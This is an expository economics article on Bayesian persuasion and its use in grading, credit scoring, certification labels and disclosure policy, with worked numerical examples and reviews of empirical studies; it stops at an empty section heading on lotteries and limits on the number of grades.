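# Designing grading and disclosure policies as Bayesian persuasion: credit scores, performance feedback and government information release

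## The persuasion model and what it assumes

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how one party influences another's decision by choosing in advance what the other will be able to learn. Schools do this when they set a grading scale, credit bureaus when they design a score, employers when they decide how much to tell staff about their work, and regulators when they decide which findings from a bank inspection to publish. In the model, the people who read the grades or scores know the rule behind them and interpret them accordingly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, gave the model its name and standard form. They showed that one person can often gain by controlling what another learns, without lying, even if the second person is fully rational and understands the first person's motive.

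The designer (called the "sender" in most papers) chooses the rule, and the receiver sees the message and acts on it.

### A school and a recruiter

Suppose that three in ten students at a school are skilled. A recruiter decides whether to hire each student, and gets a payoff of 1 for hiring a skilled student or turning away an unskilled one, and 0 for either mistake. The recruiter therefore hires a student whenever the chance that the student is skilled is at least one half. The school gets a payoff of 1 for each student hired, skilled or not. This example has the same structure and numbers as Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor and a judge.

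The state is whether a given student is skilled. The prior is the recruiter's belief before seeing any grade, a 30% chance that the student is skilled, and the posterior is the recruiter's belief after seeing the grade. The school's grading policy is a disclosure rule, which maps states to messages, possibly with some randomness. The school fixes this rule before it learns which students are skilled. Most papers call the rule a "signal" or an "experiment".

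If the school gives everyone the same transcript, the recruiter sees a 30% chance of skill in each student and hires nobody. If the school reports skill exactly, the recruiter hires the skilled students and the school places 30%. The school can place more by giving some unskilled students the same grade as the skilled ones. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) find the best rule by sorting ten people into two bins, and the same method works here. Under exact reporting, three skilled students have an A and seven unskilled students have a B. If the school moves one unskilled student into the A group, an A means a 3/4 chance of skill, and the recruiter still hires everyone who has one. Moving a second lowers the chance to 3/5, and moving a third lowers it to exactly 1/2, at which the recruiter still hires. A fourth would lower it to 3/7, and the recruiter would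 hire nobody. The school therefore moves three, and six students in ten find jobs.

The school's rule is to give an A to every skilled student and to each unskilled student with probability 3/7, and a B to the rest. The share of As is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The recruiter knows that 70% of students are unskilled and that the school chose the rule to maximise placements, but still hires 60% of all students.

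Only the school benefits from its best grading rule. With no grades, the recruiter rejects everyone and is right about seven students in ten. Under the school's rule, the recruiter is right about the three skilled students with an A and the four unskilled students with a B, which is again seven in ten. Exact grades would make every decision correct, but the school releases just enough information to change the recruiter's behaviour.

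Two features of this rule hold much more widely, as Kamenica and Gentzkow prove. When the receiver takes the action the designer likes least, the receiver is certain that this action is right: nobody with a B is skilled. If some were, the school could move them up to an A, which would place them and make an A more convincing besides. And when the receiver does what the designer wants, the receiver is only just willing to. If the recruiter strictly preferred to hire A students, the school would have room for a few more unskilled ones. (The example assumes that an indifferent recruiter hires. A recruiter who wanted slightly better than even odds would cost the school very little, since it would only have to shave the 3/7 a bit.)

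All of this depends on commitment, the school's ability to bind itself to the rule before it learns the states. Once the grades are out, the school would like to upgrade the four unskilled students who hold Bs.

### Beliefs that average to the prior

The recruiter ends up with a posterior of 1/2 for six students in ten and 0 for the other four. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. The two must match because grades do not change how many students are skilled, so good news about some students has to be offset by bad news about others. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors Bayes plausible if its average equals the prior.

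Any disclosure rule produces Bayes-plausible posteriors, and for any Bayes-plausible set of posteriors, some rule produces it. Under that rule, the probability of sending a message in a given state equals the posterior on that state after the message, times the overall probability of the message, divided by the prior on the state. An unskilled student gets an A with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, and a skilled student gets one with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1. The designer can therefore search directly over posteriors instead of grading rules. Two messages that lead to the same action can be merged without changing what the receiver does, so a recruiter who only hires or rejects needs at most two grades.

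The school's best rule can be found by plotting its payoff *v*(*p*) against the recruiter's belief *p* that a student is skilled. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below one half and 1 from one half upwards. A rule that splits the prior into two posteriors earns the school a weighted average of the payoffs at those posteriors. On the graph, this average lies on the straight line between the two points, directly above the prior. The school's highest possible payoff is therefore the height, at the prior, of the smallest concave function lying on or above *v*. Finding that function is called concavification. Here it rises in a straight line from 0 at *p* = 0 to 1 at *p* = 1/2 and is flat after that, so its height is 2*p* up to one half. At the prior of 0.3 the height is 0.6, the same 60% as before, and the ends of the line segment, 0 and 1/2, are the posteriors that the best rule creates.

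The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) traces the technique to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's earlier work on repeated games in which one player knows more than the other, and credits Kamenica and Gentzkow with stating it in terms of commitment.

The same picture shows that a designer can gain exactly when the concave function lies strictly above *v* at the prior. A school where most students are skilled gains nothing, because the recruiter already hires everyone and grades could only reduce hiring. Saying nothing is best whatever the prior if *v* is concave throughout, and full disclosure is best if *v* is convex throughout. The step in the hiring example is neither, and Kamenica and Gentzkow explain why the school gains there. The recruiter does not hire by default, and small changes in belief around the prior do not change that decision. Bad news about a student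 therefore does not hurt the school, since the recruiter would have rejected that student anyway, while sufficiently good news wins a placement.

### When only the expected state matters

With two states, a belief is a single number and the graph is easy to draw. But ability usually has more than two levels, and with fifty levels a belief is a list of fifty probabilities. Much applied work simplifies this by assuming that the designer's payoff depends only on the state the receiver expects. This is called the posterior-mean case or, in some papers, linear persuasion. The designer's payoff can then be written as *V*(*m*), where *m* is the expected state. If a recruiter hires anyone whose expected ability passes some threshold, *V* is a step function. If the recruiter pays a wage equal to expected ability and the school cares about the average wage, *V* is a straight line. Every grading rule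 is then equally good, because average expected ability is the same under all of them.

Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, describe *V* as a reduced form that summarizes in one curve whatever happens after the message, whether that is a single hiring decision or the response of a whole market. In the simplest version, with a single receiver who chooses an action, the assumption amounts to risk neutrality about the state for both the designer and the receiver. It also covers a designer who cares about the expectation of some function of ability, because that function can be relabelled as the state, but it is still restrictive. *Persuasion and Matching* notes that economists have made progress on this case but understand the general one far less well.

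A designer can bring about a distribution of expectations only if it averages to the prior mean, but that condition is no longer sufficient. Suppose a third of a class has ability 40, a third 60 and a third 80, for a mean of 60. If the school separates the weakest students and pools the rest under one grade, the recruiter expects 40 from a third of the class and 70 from the other two thirds, which averages to 60. Expecting 80 from half the class and 40 from the other half also averages to 60, but no grading rule can produce those expectations. The best half of the class consists of all the 80s and half of the 60s, and its mean ability is only 73⅓.

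In general, the prior must be a mean-preserving spread of the distribution of posterior means. This means that scattering each posterior mean around itself, without moving its average, can reproduce the distribution of true abilities. Equivalently, the two distributions must have the same mean, and for every threshold *x* the average shortfall below *x* (counting zero for anyone above it) must be no larger for the posterior means than for the true abilities. The impossible plan fails this test at *x* = 60, where half the class falls short by 20, giving an average shortfall of 10, compared with 6⅔ for the true abilities.

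Kolotilin (2018), in *Optimal information disclosure*, and Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*, use this characterisation to analyse posterior-mean problems. Economists often attribute it to a 1965 theorem by Volker Strassen. Sinander (2026), in *Not Strassen's theorem*, argues that this is a mistake and gives a full proof of the correct result. Strassen's theorem applies when one can choose the state variable along with the message, as long as the state has the right distribution, but a school has to grade the students it already has. The proof also requires a source of randomness unrelated to the state, such as a coin the school can toss.

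Kamenica and Gentzkow show that concavifying *V* itself and reading the graph at the prior mean correctly determines whether the designer can gain at all, but gives only an upper bound on the designer's best payoff. In their example, the state is −1, 0 or 1 and *V*(*m*) = *m*². The smallest concave function above *V* is flat at 1, but a payoff of 1 would require the receiver always to expect −1 or 1, which no rule can achieve because the state is sometimes 0. If the three states are equally likely, the designer's best payoff is 2/3, from full disclosure.

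### Cheap talk, hard evidence and costly signals

Economists had studied strategic communication for decades before 2011, mostly in settings where the informed party could not commit in advance to a disclosure policy. Comparing the persuasion model with those models shows what commitment adds.

In cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed in 1982, the informed party can send any message without penalty after learning the state. A school in that position gives everybody an A, so the recruiter ignores the grades and nobody finds a job. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, compare conviction rates in the original courtroom example, which are 0% without commitment, 30% if the prosecutor can commit but not randomize, and 60% with full commitment.

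Cheap talk can be useful even when the speaker's preferences do not depend on the state. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, give the example of a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good, each with probability one half. The think tank's payoff is 2 if the second reform passes, 1 if the first does and 0 if neither does. The lawmaker passes a reform only if at least 75% sure that it is good. Fully honest advice is not credible, because the think tank would always recommend the second reform. It can instead recommend the second reform whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it is not, and otherwise recommend the first. When the second is recommended, the lawmaker is exactly 75% sure that it is good and passes it half the time. Either recommendation then gives the think tank an expected payoff of 1, so it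 has no reason to deviate from this policy and the advice is credible. Lipnowski and Ravid show that for all such speakers, every message they send must give them the same expected payoff. On the graph of the speaker's payoff against the listener's belief, they can therefore join points only by flat lines, whereas a committed designer can also use sloping ones. The think tank's best expected payoff is 1 with cheap talk, while the sloping line gives it 5/3 with commitment.

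Kamenica and Lin also find that, with finitely many states and actions and for almost all preferences, commitment is valuable if and only if the committed designer does strictly better by randomising. To see why commitment is valuable only if randomising helps, suppose the best rule involves no chance, and that in some state the designer would rather have the receiver act on a different message. The designer could then do better by sending that other message in that state with a small probability, without changing how the receiver responds to either message, which contradicts the rule being the best. A best rule without chance therefore leaves the designer no wish to deviate, so it works as cheap talk too. Kamenica and Lin call grading fair if students who are alike in every relevant respect get the same grade, and a school that gains from committing to a grading policy necessarily prefers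 an unfair one. In the hiring example, three of seven equally unskilled students get As by luck.

With hard evidence, by contrast, the informed party can stay silent but cannot forge anything. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom established the classic result in 1981, that the informed party gains nothing by staying silent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* sets out the steps for firms, which also apply to the class with abilities 40, 60 and 80. If each student can choose whether to show a recruiter an exact and verifiable transcript, the 80s show theirs. A silent student now has an expected ability of 50, so the 60s show theirs as well, and the recruiter can infer that anyone still silent is a 40. Economists call this unraveling. In the two-state hiring example it places 30%, the same as full disclosure, because the recruiter reads a missing transcript as bad news.

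Hard evidence can nonetheless give the designer the same payoff as commitment. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) shows that if the state is rich enough, the designer can obtain the commitment payoff without randomizing, and that when the receiver has only two actions, verifiable messages alone are enough to obtain it. For the school, a rich state means that students differ in many incidental ways besides skill. The school could then replace the coin with a list of all the skilled students and three sevenths of the others, and prove that each student on it belongs there.

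In costly signalling, which Michael Spence modelled in 1973, a message is credible because it is hard to send, and harder for some people than for others. A skilled student takes a hard degree that an unskilled student would find too painful to finish, so the recruiter infers skill from the degree. In the persuasion model, sending a message takes no effort or money, and the recruiter believes an A only because the school cannot depart from its grading rule. The mathematics of the two models is closely related. *A belief-based approach to signaling* (Koessler, Laclau and Tomala, 2025) covers both cheap talk and costly signalling by searching over Bayes-plausible beliefs, as in persuasion, and adding the condition that the informed party must want to send the messages.

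Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating can give the designer more than the persuasion payoff, so the school can achieve at most 60% through information, however weak its power to commit.

### From the example to real disclosure rules

A grade fits the model most directly. The school designs the grading rule, the state is a student's ability, and the receiver is a recruiter who decides whether to hire. For a credit score, the designer is the bureau, the state is the borrower's risk of default, and the receiver is a lender who decides whether to lend and at what rate. In a performance review, the receiver is instead the person being assessed. The employer chooses how finely to report the worker's results, and the worker responds with more or less effort. For a public warning, an agency decides how dangerous a storm or faulty product must be before it alerts the public,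 and citizens decide whether to leave home or stop using the product. The designer need not be selfish, since an agency that cares only about the public's welfare may still think people are less cautious than they should be. Full disclosure is best, and there is nothing to design, unless the two sides would sometimes choose differently given the same facts.

### The premises

Commitment is the premise that most needs defending, and Kamenica and Gentzkow give several reasons to accept it as an approximation. Sometimes the law imposes it, as when *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) required American prosecutors to hand over material evidence that favours the accused. A school can publish a coarse grading policy, and an agency that rates hospitals can publish its scoring procedure. Firms decide in advance what information to collect for performance reviews. Leading medical journals will consider the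 results of a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. The premise is also somewhat weaker than it sounds. If the designer chooses a test publicly, sees the result privately, and can withhold but not falsify it, the outcomes are the same as under full commitment, because the receiver treats silence with suspicion. None of this justifies the premise if a school can quietly turn Bs into As, and how often institutions keep to their announced rules is an empirical question.

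Two related assumptions are milder. The first is that the designer can produce information of any precision. This is harmless even for a school that observes only exam scores, never skill itself, if the state is defined as whatever the most informative available exam would show. The second is that the receiver has no other source of information. A recruiter who interviews candidates violates this assumption. The violation matters in the hiring example because an A leaves the recruiter exactly indifferent, so one poor interview answer would change the decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow treat receivers with their own information as an extension.

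The model also assumes that both sides share a prior and that the designer knows it. The 60% figure depends heavily on this prior. If the school applies the same rule but the recruiter believes that only a quarter of the students are skilled, the recruiter gives an A student a 44% chance of being skilled, and the school places nobody. *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) studies a designer who does not know the receiver's prior and judges each rule by the prior that would be worst for it. Two messages are still enough, but the designer hedges instead of trying to make the receiver exactly indifferent at a single prior.

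Finally, the receiver updates by Bayes' rule. To read an A correctly, the recruiter has to know the grading policy, recall what share of students are skilled, and work out what share of As goes to unskilled students. The school could give the entire class As if the recruiter took every A at face value, and would place no students if the recruiter distrusted grades too much. Real receivers may well err in either direction.

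## Why a school may prefer coarse grades to exact ones

A school whose students differ widely in ability has to decide which students to tell apart and which to group under one grade. In the posterior-mean case, the curvature of the school's payoff function *V*(*m*) determines this choice.

### Reading the rule off the payoff curve

Suppose a school has two equally common kinds of student, with abilities 0.4 and 0.8. If it gives them different grades, its average payoff is halfway between *V*(0.4) and *V*(0.8). If it gives them the same grade, the recruiter expects an ability of 0.6 from each, and the payoff is *V*(0.6). Separating them gives a higher payoff when *V* is convex (getting steeper), because the halfway point then lies above the curve. This is the case for a school that cares mostly about placing a few graduates in outstanding jobs. A school that mainly wants its graduates to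 avoid bad jobs has a concave *V* (getting flatter), so the halfway point lies below the curve and pooling both kinds under one grade gives a higher payoff.

Many hiring markets plausibly produce a curve that is convex at first and then concave. Suppose recruiters differ in how much ability they demand, and the school does not know which recruiter a student will meet. *V*(*m*) is then the share of recruiters whose threshold is *m* or lower. If most thresholds lie near some middle value, this share rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. Kolotilin shows in *Optimal information disclosure* that the school should then disclose everything, disclose nothing, or use upper censorship, which reveals abilities below a cutoff exactly and pools everyone above it.

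The cutoff balances two effects. Moving one more student into the pool raises what recruiters expect of that student but slightly lowers what they expect of everyone already there. If *s* is the cutoff and *r* is the mean ability of the pool, the effects cancel when *V*(*r*) − *V*(*s*) = *V*′(*r*)(*r* − *s*). On the graph, the tangent to the curve at *r* meets the curve again at *s*. For example, if ability is uniform on [0,1] and the thresholds have density 6*m*(1 − *m*), which peaks at one half, then *V*(*m*) = 3*m*² − 2*m*³. The cutoff is then 1/4, and the pool has mean ability 5/8. Upper censorship places 52.6% of students, compared with 50% under either exact grades or a single grade for everyone.

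If the curve is concave first and convex afterwards, the best rule can be to give weak students the same grade and strong students exact grades. If the curve switches between concave and convex more than once, the best rule may not be monotone, so a stronger student sometimes gets a worse grade than a weaker one.

### One hiring threshold

The gain from coarse grading is much larger when all recruiters use the same threshold. Suppose ability is again uniform on [0,1] and every recruiter hires a student whose expected ability is at least 0.6. *V* then jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.6, an extreme version of the convex-then-concave shape. With exact grades, recruiters hire only the students above 0.6, who are 40% of the class. If the school instead gives the same grade to everyone above some cutoff *c*, the mean ability of that group is (1 + *c*)/2. This equals 0.6 when *c* is 0.2, so the school can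 place 80% of the class. It cannot place more, because any larger share of the class would average below 0.6.

The school can report the exact abilities of the bottom fifth of students or fail them all. Recruiters reject these students either way, so a simple cutoff rule does as well here as upper censorship.

As in the example with skilled and unskilled students, recruiters are exactly indifferent about hiring from the pool. Suppose a recruiter's payoff from a hire is the student's ability minus 0.6. In a class of 100, exact grades lead to 40 hires with an average payoff of 0.2, for a total of 8. Pooling adds 40 hires with an average payoff of -0.2, which brings the total down to zero. Recruiters would also get zero with no grades at all, because they would expect every student to have an ability of 0.5 and would hire nobody.

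Coarse grades benefit the school and the students with ability between 0.2 and 0.6, who would not find work under exact grades. The bottom fifth are no worse off. Students above 0.6 find work under both rules, so they lose nothing if all jobs are alike. But if wages equal expected ability, the best student's wage falls from 1 to 0.6.

Under Kolotilin's general test, exact grades are optimal if and only if the school would rather reveal any two types of student than pool them, whatever the proportions. The threshold example fails this test. If a student of ability 0.5 is pooled with one of ability 0.8, their expected ability is 0.65 and both find jobs, whereas with exact grades only the stronger one does.

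Checking pairs is enough, even though a school could pool fifty abilities under one grade, because the school can split any such group into smaller groups of at most two abilities without changing how recruiters respond. For example, a pool spread evenly around 0.5 splits into 0.4 with 0.6, 0.3 with 0.7 and so on, and the recruiter expects 0.5 from each pair. If the school would rather reveal every pair, it can then separate the two abilities in each pair, one pair at a time, without ever doing worse. In the posterior-mean case, the test is whether *V* is convex over the whole range of abilities. The matching condition for giving everyone the same grade is that *V* never rises above its tangent at the class's mean ability.

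A more accurate interview can leave an employer worse off, because the school may respond with looser grades. In another of Kolotilin's examples, a fifth of students are good, the employer hires anyone at least as likely to be good as bad, and an interview correctly identifies a student's type with probability *p*. If *p* is below about 0.71, the school grades strictly enough that students with a good grade get the job even after a bad interview. If *p* is a little higher, the school gives many more good grades and accepts that those who interview badly won't be hired. As *p* rises from 0.70 to 0.75, the share of students with a good grade jumps from 29% to 80%. If a good hire is worth 1 and a bad one −1, the employer's payoff falls from about 0.11 per student to zero.

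### Many schools and a fixed set of jobs

In the threshold example, recruiters have room for anyone who looks good enough, so a school can place more students without displacing those from other schools. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2010), in *Information Disclosure and Unraveling in Matching Markets*, instead study many small schools whose students compete for a fixed set of jobs, which everyone ranks in the same order. Employers rank students by expected ability, and higher-ranked students get better jobs. Each school chooses its transcripts to maximise the average desirability of its students' jobs. The curve *V* now shows which job a student gets at each level of expected ability, and it depends on what all the other schools disclose.

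In one of their examples, abilities are uniform between 0 and 100 at half of the schools and between 0 and 50 at the other half. Job desirability is uniform between 0 and 100. If every school grades exactly, a student of ability 50 gets a job of desirability 75, because three quarters of all students are weaker. Above 50, additional ability improves a student's job by less, because it moves the student past fewer rivals. At a school with the full range of abilities, students get jobs with an average desirability of 62.5 under exact grades. If that school alone stops disclosing grades, employers expect an ability of 50 from each of its students, and all of them get jobs of desirability 75.

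Exact grading everywhere is therefore not an equilibrium, but these schools cannot all gain the extra 12.5 points. In equilibrium, the weaker schools reveal everything and the full-range schools compress their transcripts so that no student has an expected ability above 75. The schedule becomes a straight line, along which no school gains by revealing more or less. The average job is 66.7 at the full-range schools and falls from 37.5 to 33.3 at the weaker schools. The average across all schools is still 50, as it was under exact grades, because coarse transcripts change only who gets which job, not the jobs available.

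Ostrovsky and Schwarz prove that the equilibrium schedule can't be strictly concave over any stretch, because a school placing students there would gain by mixing them. Where schools do mix students, the schedule must be a straight line, because on a strictly convex stretch they would gain by telling the students apart. These conditions imply that all equilibria have the same overall distribution of expected ability, however the students are divided among schools, as long as there is no gap in the range of expected abilities that schools produce. If the schedule under exact grading is convex, schools disclose everything. If it is S-shaped, they report abilities truthfully up to some level and mix students above it, much as a single school does under upper censorship.

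Whether coarse grading harms society depends on how the value of a match varies with ability and job desirability. If a match produces ability times desirability, random assignment in the example yields 1,875 per student, perfect sorting 2,604 and the equilibrium 2,500, so coarse grading loses about 14% of the gain from sorting. If talent matters more in the less desirable jobs, coarse grading helps. The equilibrium with coarse grades depends on rigid wages. When all employers can adjust their pay, the wage schedule under exact grades is convex in ability, and full disclosure is an equilibrium.

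Requiring exact transcripts may not eliminate the loss either. When information about students arrives gradually and schools disclose more than the equilibrium amount, some employers and students prefer to sign contracts before all the grades are available. American judges, for example, were interviewing future law clerks at the start of the second year of a three-year degree, when students had only a third of their grades. When schools disclose the equilibrium amount, nobody gains from signing early, because the schedule is convex and a student who waits can expect a job at least as good.

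American practice at the time fitted the idea that many schools prefer not to report performance exactly. Stanford's business school graded on a curve but had a norm of not showing the results to employers. Close to half of the undergraduate grades at Harvard were A or A−, and nearly 40% of high schools withheld class rank from colleges. Harvard's grades were compressed at the top, as the S-shaped case predicts, but lenient professors could have produced this pattern without any strategy by the school.

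### Coarse grades from a designer who wants to inform

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, show that a designer with the opposite motive can also prefer coarse grades. Their designer is a certifier, such as a non-profit that awards environmental labels, whose only aim is to make the public's estimate of quality as accurate as possible. It would publish every score if it could. But firms have to apply for certification, which takes time and effort, and a mediocre firm will not apply for a score that shows it to be mediocre.

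Suppose quality is uniform on [0,1], a firm's payoff is the quality that the public expects of it, and applying costs 0.4. Under exact scores, firms apply if their quality is above some level *x*, and the public expects *x*/2 from the rest. A firm at *x* is indifferent between applying and not applying, so *x* − 0.4 = *x*/2. This gives *x* = 0.8, so only the top fifth apply. With a pass mark of 0.5, the public expects 0.75 from a firm that passes and 0.25 from one that does not apply. The difference exceeds the cost, so the whole top half applies. An "honours" scheme, which reports exact scores above 0.8 and a plain pass between 0.4 and 0.8, gets even more firms to apply. The public expects 0.6 from a firm with a plain pass and 0.2 from a firm that does not apply. The difference just covers the cost, so the top 60% apply.

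| Scheme | Share of firms applying | Mean squared error of the public's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No certification | 0% | 0.083 |
| Exact scores | 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass/fail | 50% | 0.021 |
| Honours | 60% | 0.011 |

For a general cost *c* of up to one half, the error is 2*c*³/3 under exact scores, 1/48 under pass/fail and *c*³/6 under honours. Exact scores beat pass/fail when *c* is small, but honours always beats exact scores. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that exact grading is never the most informative scheme if applying costs anything, whatever the distribution of quality. A certifier using exact scores can instead give a plain pass to firms in a narrow band around the lowest quality that applies. This loses very little accuracy because those firms are nearly identical, and it draws in firms that the public previously could not tell from the worst.

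They also prove that the best scheme is always either pass/fail or honours. Pass/fail can be the better of the two when high quality is rare and applying is expensive, because naming the best firms then takes too much prestige away from a plain pass. When high quality is common, exact scores may attract no applicants at application costs where a pass mark still attracts some.

This argument for coarse grades depends on voluntary participation. A certifier that can compel firms to take part, or test them without their help, has no reason to grade coarsely. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found exact or finely divided grades on only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries, but on all 5 mandatory ones. In the US, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the product's energy use and expected running cost. Five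 mandatory labels are a small sample, and consumers may find coarse labels easier to read. However, Harbaugh and Rasmusen note that the US Federal Trade Commission considered replacing the EnergyGuide figures with stars and concluded from its own tests that consumers learned most from exact costs.

This argument does little to explain ordinary transcripts, because enrolled students cannot opt out of being graded. It fits recommendation letters better, since weak students do not ask for them, middling students get a standard favourable letter, and the best students get a letter that describes them individually.

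The pattern of pooling can help distinguish the two motives. A school that wants placements gives its best students the same grade as good ones, while a certifier that wants to inform identifies the best and pools the middle. Coarse grades leave the recruiter in the threshold example no better off than no grades would, but the public in the certification example learns more from honours grading than from exact scores.

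### How employers respond to less informative transcripts

MBA students at some leading American business schools agree among themselves not to tell recruiters their grades until after they are hired, which comes close to an experiment with the no-grades policy. Floyd, Tomar and Lee (2024), in *Making the Grade (But Not Disclosing It)*, find that such policies weaken the link between a student's grades and the desirability of the employer. Pooling should have this effect, since top firms can no longer pick out the top students. Students also put about 4.9% less effort into a given course. Yang (2022), in *New Study Explores the Role of Grades in MBA Recruiting*, reports that the comparison group was part-time students at the same schools, who were not subject to the policy. Graduates under nondisclosure left their first employer about 3.7 months sooner and were 12.8% less likely to stay more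 than two years. Worse matches would explain this, and would mean that some of the harm from nondisclosure falls on employers, as in the threshold example. But these students also did more outside the classroom, and the wider skills and contacts they gained may have made it easier to change jobs.

If students can reveal their own grades, a school may not be able to keep them hidden, because by the unraveling argument recruiters should assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Lane and Zhou (2022), in *Failure of unravelling theory*, tested this with 12,301 fictitious applications to British graduate jobs between 2019 and 2021. They randomly varied the class of degree on the CV, from a first through an upper second (2:1) and a lower second (2:2) to a third. Employers replied positively to 15% of applicants with a first, 13.1% with a 2:1, 11.3% with a 2:2 and 10.3% with a third. When the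 CV did not state the class, the rate was 12.6%, close to the simple average of the four. Applicants who left out their class did about as well as those with either kind of second, and better than those with a third by a statistically significant margin.

This result makes coarse grading easier to sustain, since weaker students don't need to supply the information the school leaves out. It is less helpful to a voluntary certifier, because fewer people will apply if the public thinks reasonably well of those who don't. However, Lane and Zhou excluded vacancies that required a minimum class, and employers with that requirement are the most likely to be suspicious of missing information.

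A Danish reform shows how long a better-looking transcript helps graduates. In August 2007, Denmark replaced its ten-grade scale with a seven-grade one and converted the marks that enrolled students already held. A student with an 8 and a 10 had the same average as a student with two 9s before the change, but afterwards the first averaged 8.5 and the second 7.0. Hansen, Hvidman and Sievertsen (2021), in *Grades and Employer Learning*, followed 3,813 graduates of the universities of Copenhagen and Aarhus who were close to finishing when the scale changed. A higher average due only to the conversion raised earnings in the first two years after graduation, but they could detect no effect by the third year. The initial boost was largest for graduates with little work history or without a university-educated parent, about whom employers had less other information. Diplomas showed the old marks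 beside the new ones, so employers could have undone the conversion, but evidently many did not.

The Danish study measures how much students gain from happening to get a higher number on a coarser scale, not the effect of coarseness, but it suggests that employers soon learn what a transcript doesn't show. Pooling may therefore help a school's weaker students get a first job but give them little lasting wage premium.

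*Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals* (Pu, Abel and Carpenter, 2026) isolates the effect of coarse grades, though in an online experiment and not a real labour market. In the experiment, 926 Americans acted as hiring managers and offered wages, measured in points on the SAT mathematics scale of 200–800, to candidates who had taken a shorter test. Some managers saw grades on a nine-step scale from C− to A+, and others saw only three steps, labelled either B− to B+ or A− to A+. With the three B grades, the weight managers put on grades fell from 92% to 57%, and they relied more on their prior beliefs about candidates. Offers to the top third of candidates fell by 39 points and offers to the bottom third rose by 51. This is the transfer from strong to weak students that pooling implies. The average gap between offers and true ability grew by about 7% under either three-step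 scale.

The labels also affected offers, which would not happen if managers were simply updating as Bayesians. Managers understood that the A grades and the B grades covered the same ranges of scores, yet average offers were 12 to 14 points higher with the three A grades than under either of the other scales. Beliefs about gender also had more effect on wages when grades were coarser. For each point by which managers expected men to outscore women, the wage gap widened by 0.32 points under the nine-step scale and by 0.64 under the three A grades.

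## What is lost when a better record may never earn a worse grade

Some of the rules that maximise a school's payoff would give a stronger student a worse grade than a weaker one, or leave a student's grade to chance. Few schools could publish such a scale. A monotone rule involves no randomness, and each of its grades covers a single ability or one unbroken range of abilities, so a better record never earns a worse grade. Many familiar ratings are monotone. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *A Delegation Approach to Persuasion*, list credit ratings of financial institutions, hygiene certificates for restaurants and the conversion of marks out of 100 into letters. Some designers lose nothing by keeping to a monotone rule, while others lose half their payoff or more, depending on the shape of *V*(*m*) and on how ability is distributed.

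### Why designers keep to monotone rules

Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk (2024) point out in *On Monotone Persuasion* that students may regard a scale that sometimes rewards worse work as unfair or illegitimate, and may exploit it by losing marks on purpose. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling* that a bank might sue a rating agency that ranked it below riskier banks, and that other banks might take needless risks to get the better rating. This worry is plausible, because in some models of bank stress tests the regulator's best rule gives weaker banks higher scores. If grades are also meant to make students work, a scale on which extra marks can lower a grade is poorly suited to that purpose.

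The main argument against random rules is that they are hard to verify. In the first hiring example, the school gave each unskilled student an A with probability 3/7. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Information Design*, doubt that a designer could credibly commit to such a rule in practice. Anyone can check a published cutoff against a single transcript, but it would take many transcripts to tell a 3/7 chance from favouritism.

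### A school with two employers

Chen and colleagues give an example in which the best rule is neither random nor monotone. A school's students have grade point averages (GPAs) spread evenly between 0 and 100. Company 1 hires anyone whose expected GPA is at least 80, and company 2 hires anyone else whose expected GPA is at least 40. The school earns 1 for each student at company 1, 0.9 for each student at company 2 and nothing for the rest.

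If the school reports exact GPAs, company 1 hires the top 20% and company 2 the next 40%, so the school earns 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.56 per student. If it reports nothing, both companies expect a GPA of 50 from everyone, so company 2 hires the whole class and the school earns 0.90 per student.

Under a monotone rule, the students who go to company 1 must be everyone above some cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, they are the top fifth, and the other students average 40, just enough for company 2. The school earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. A higher cutoff would only move students from company 1 to company 2. A lower one would move some students up to company 1, gaining 0.1 each, but the remaining students would then average less than 40. To restore the average, the school would have to fail one student at the bottom for each student it moved up, losing 0.9 each time. So the school can earn at most 0.92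 under a monotone rule.

With no restriction, the school can do slightly better. Under the cutoff of 80, the A students average 90, ten points more than company 1 requires, while the B students average 40, exactly what company 2 requires. Suppose the school also gives an A to students with GPAs between 77.5 and 80 and to those below 2.5. These students average 40 together, so taking them out of the B group leaves its average at 40. Adding them to the A group lowers its average to exactly 80. Company 1 now hires 25% of the class and company 2 hires 75%, and the school earns 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.925.

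This rule gives an A to a student with a GPA of 2 and a B to a student with a GPA of 77. A student on course for a GPA of 10 would get a better grade by handing in blank papers.

Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, give a test that confirms the school cannot earn more than 0.925 under any rule. The straight line through the payoff curve at 40 and 80, where the school earns 0.9 and 1, lies on or above the curve everywhere. The school's payoff from any grade is therefore at most the height of the line at that grade's expected GPA. Expected GPAs average 50 under every rule, so the average height of the line is its height at 50, which is 0.925. (In general, the test uses a convex function that need not be straight.) With the cutoff of 80, the school's payoff is below the line only at the A grade, where the expected GPA is 90, the line's height is 1.025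 and the school earns 1. This shortfall of 0.025 on a fifth of the class accounts for the 0.005 that the school loses.

### Lotteries and limits on the number of grades

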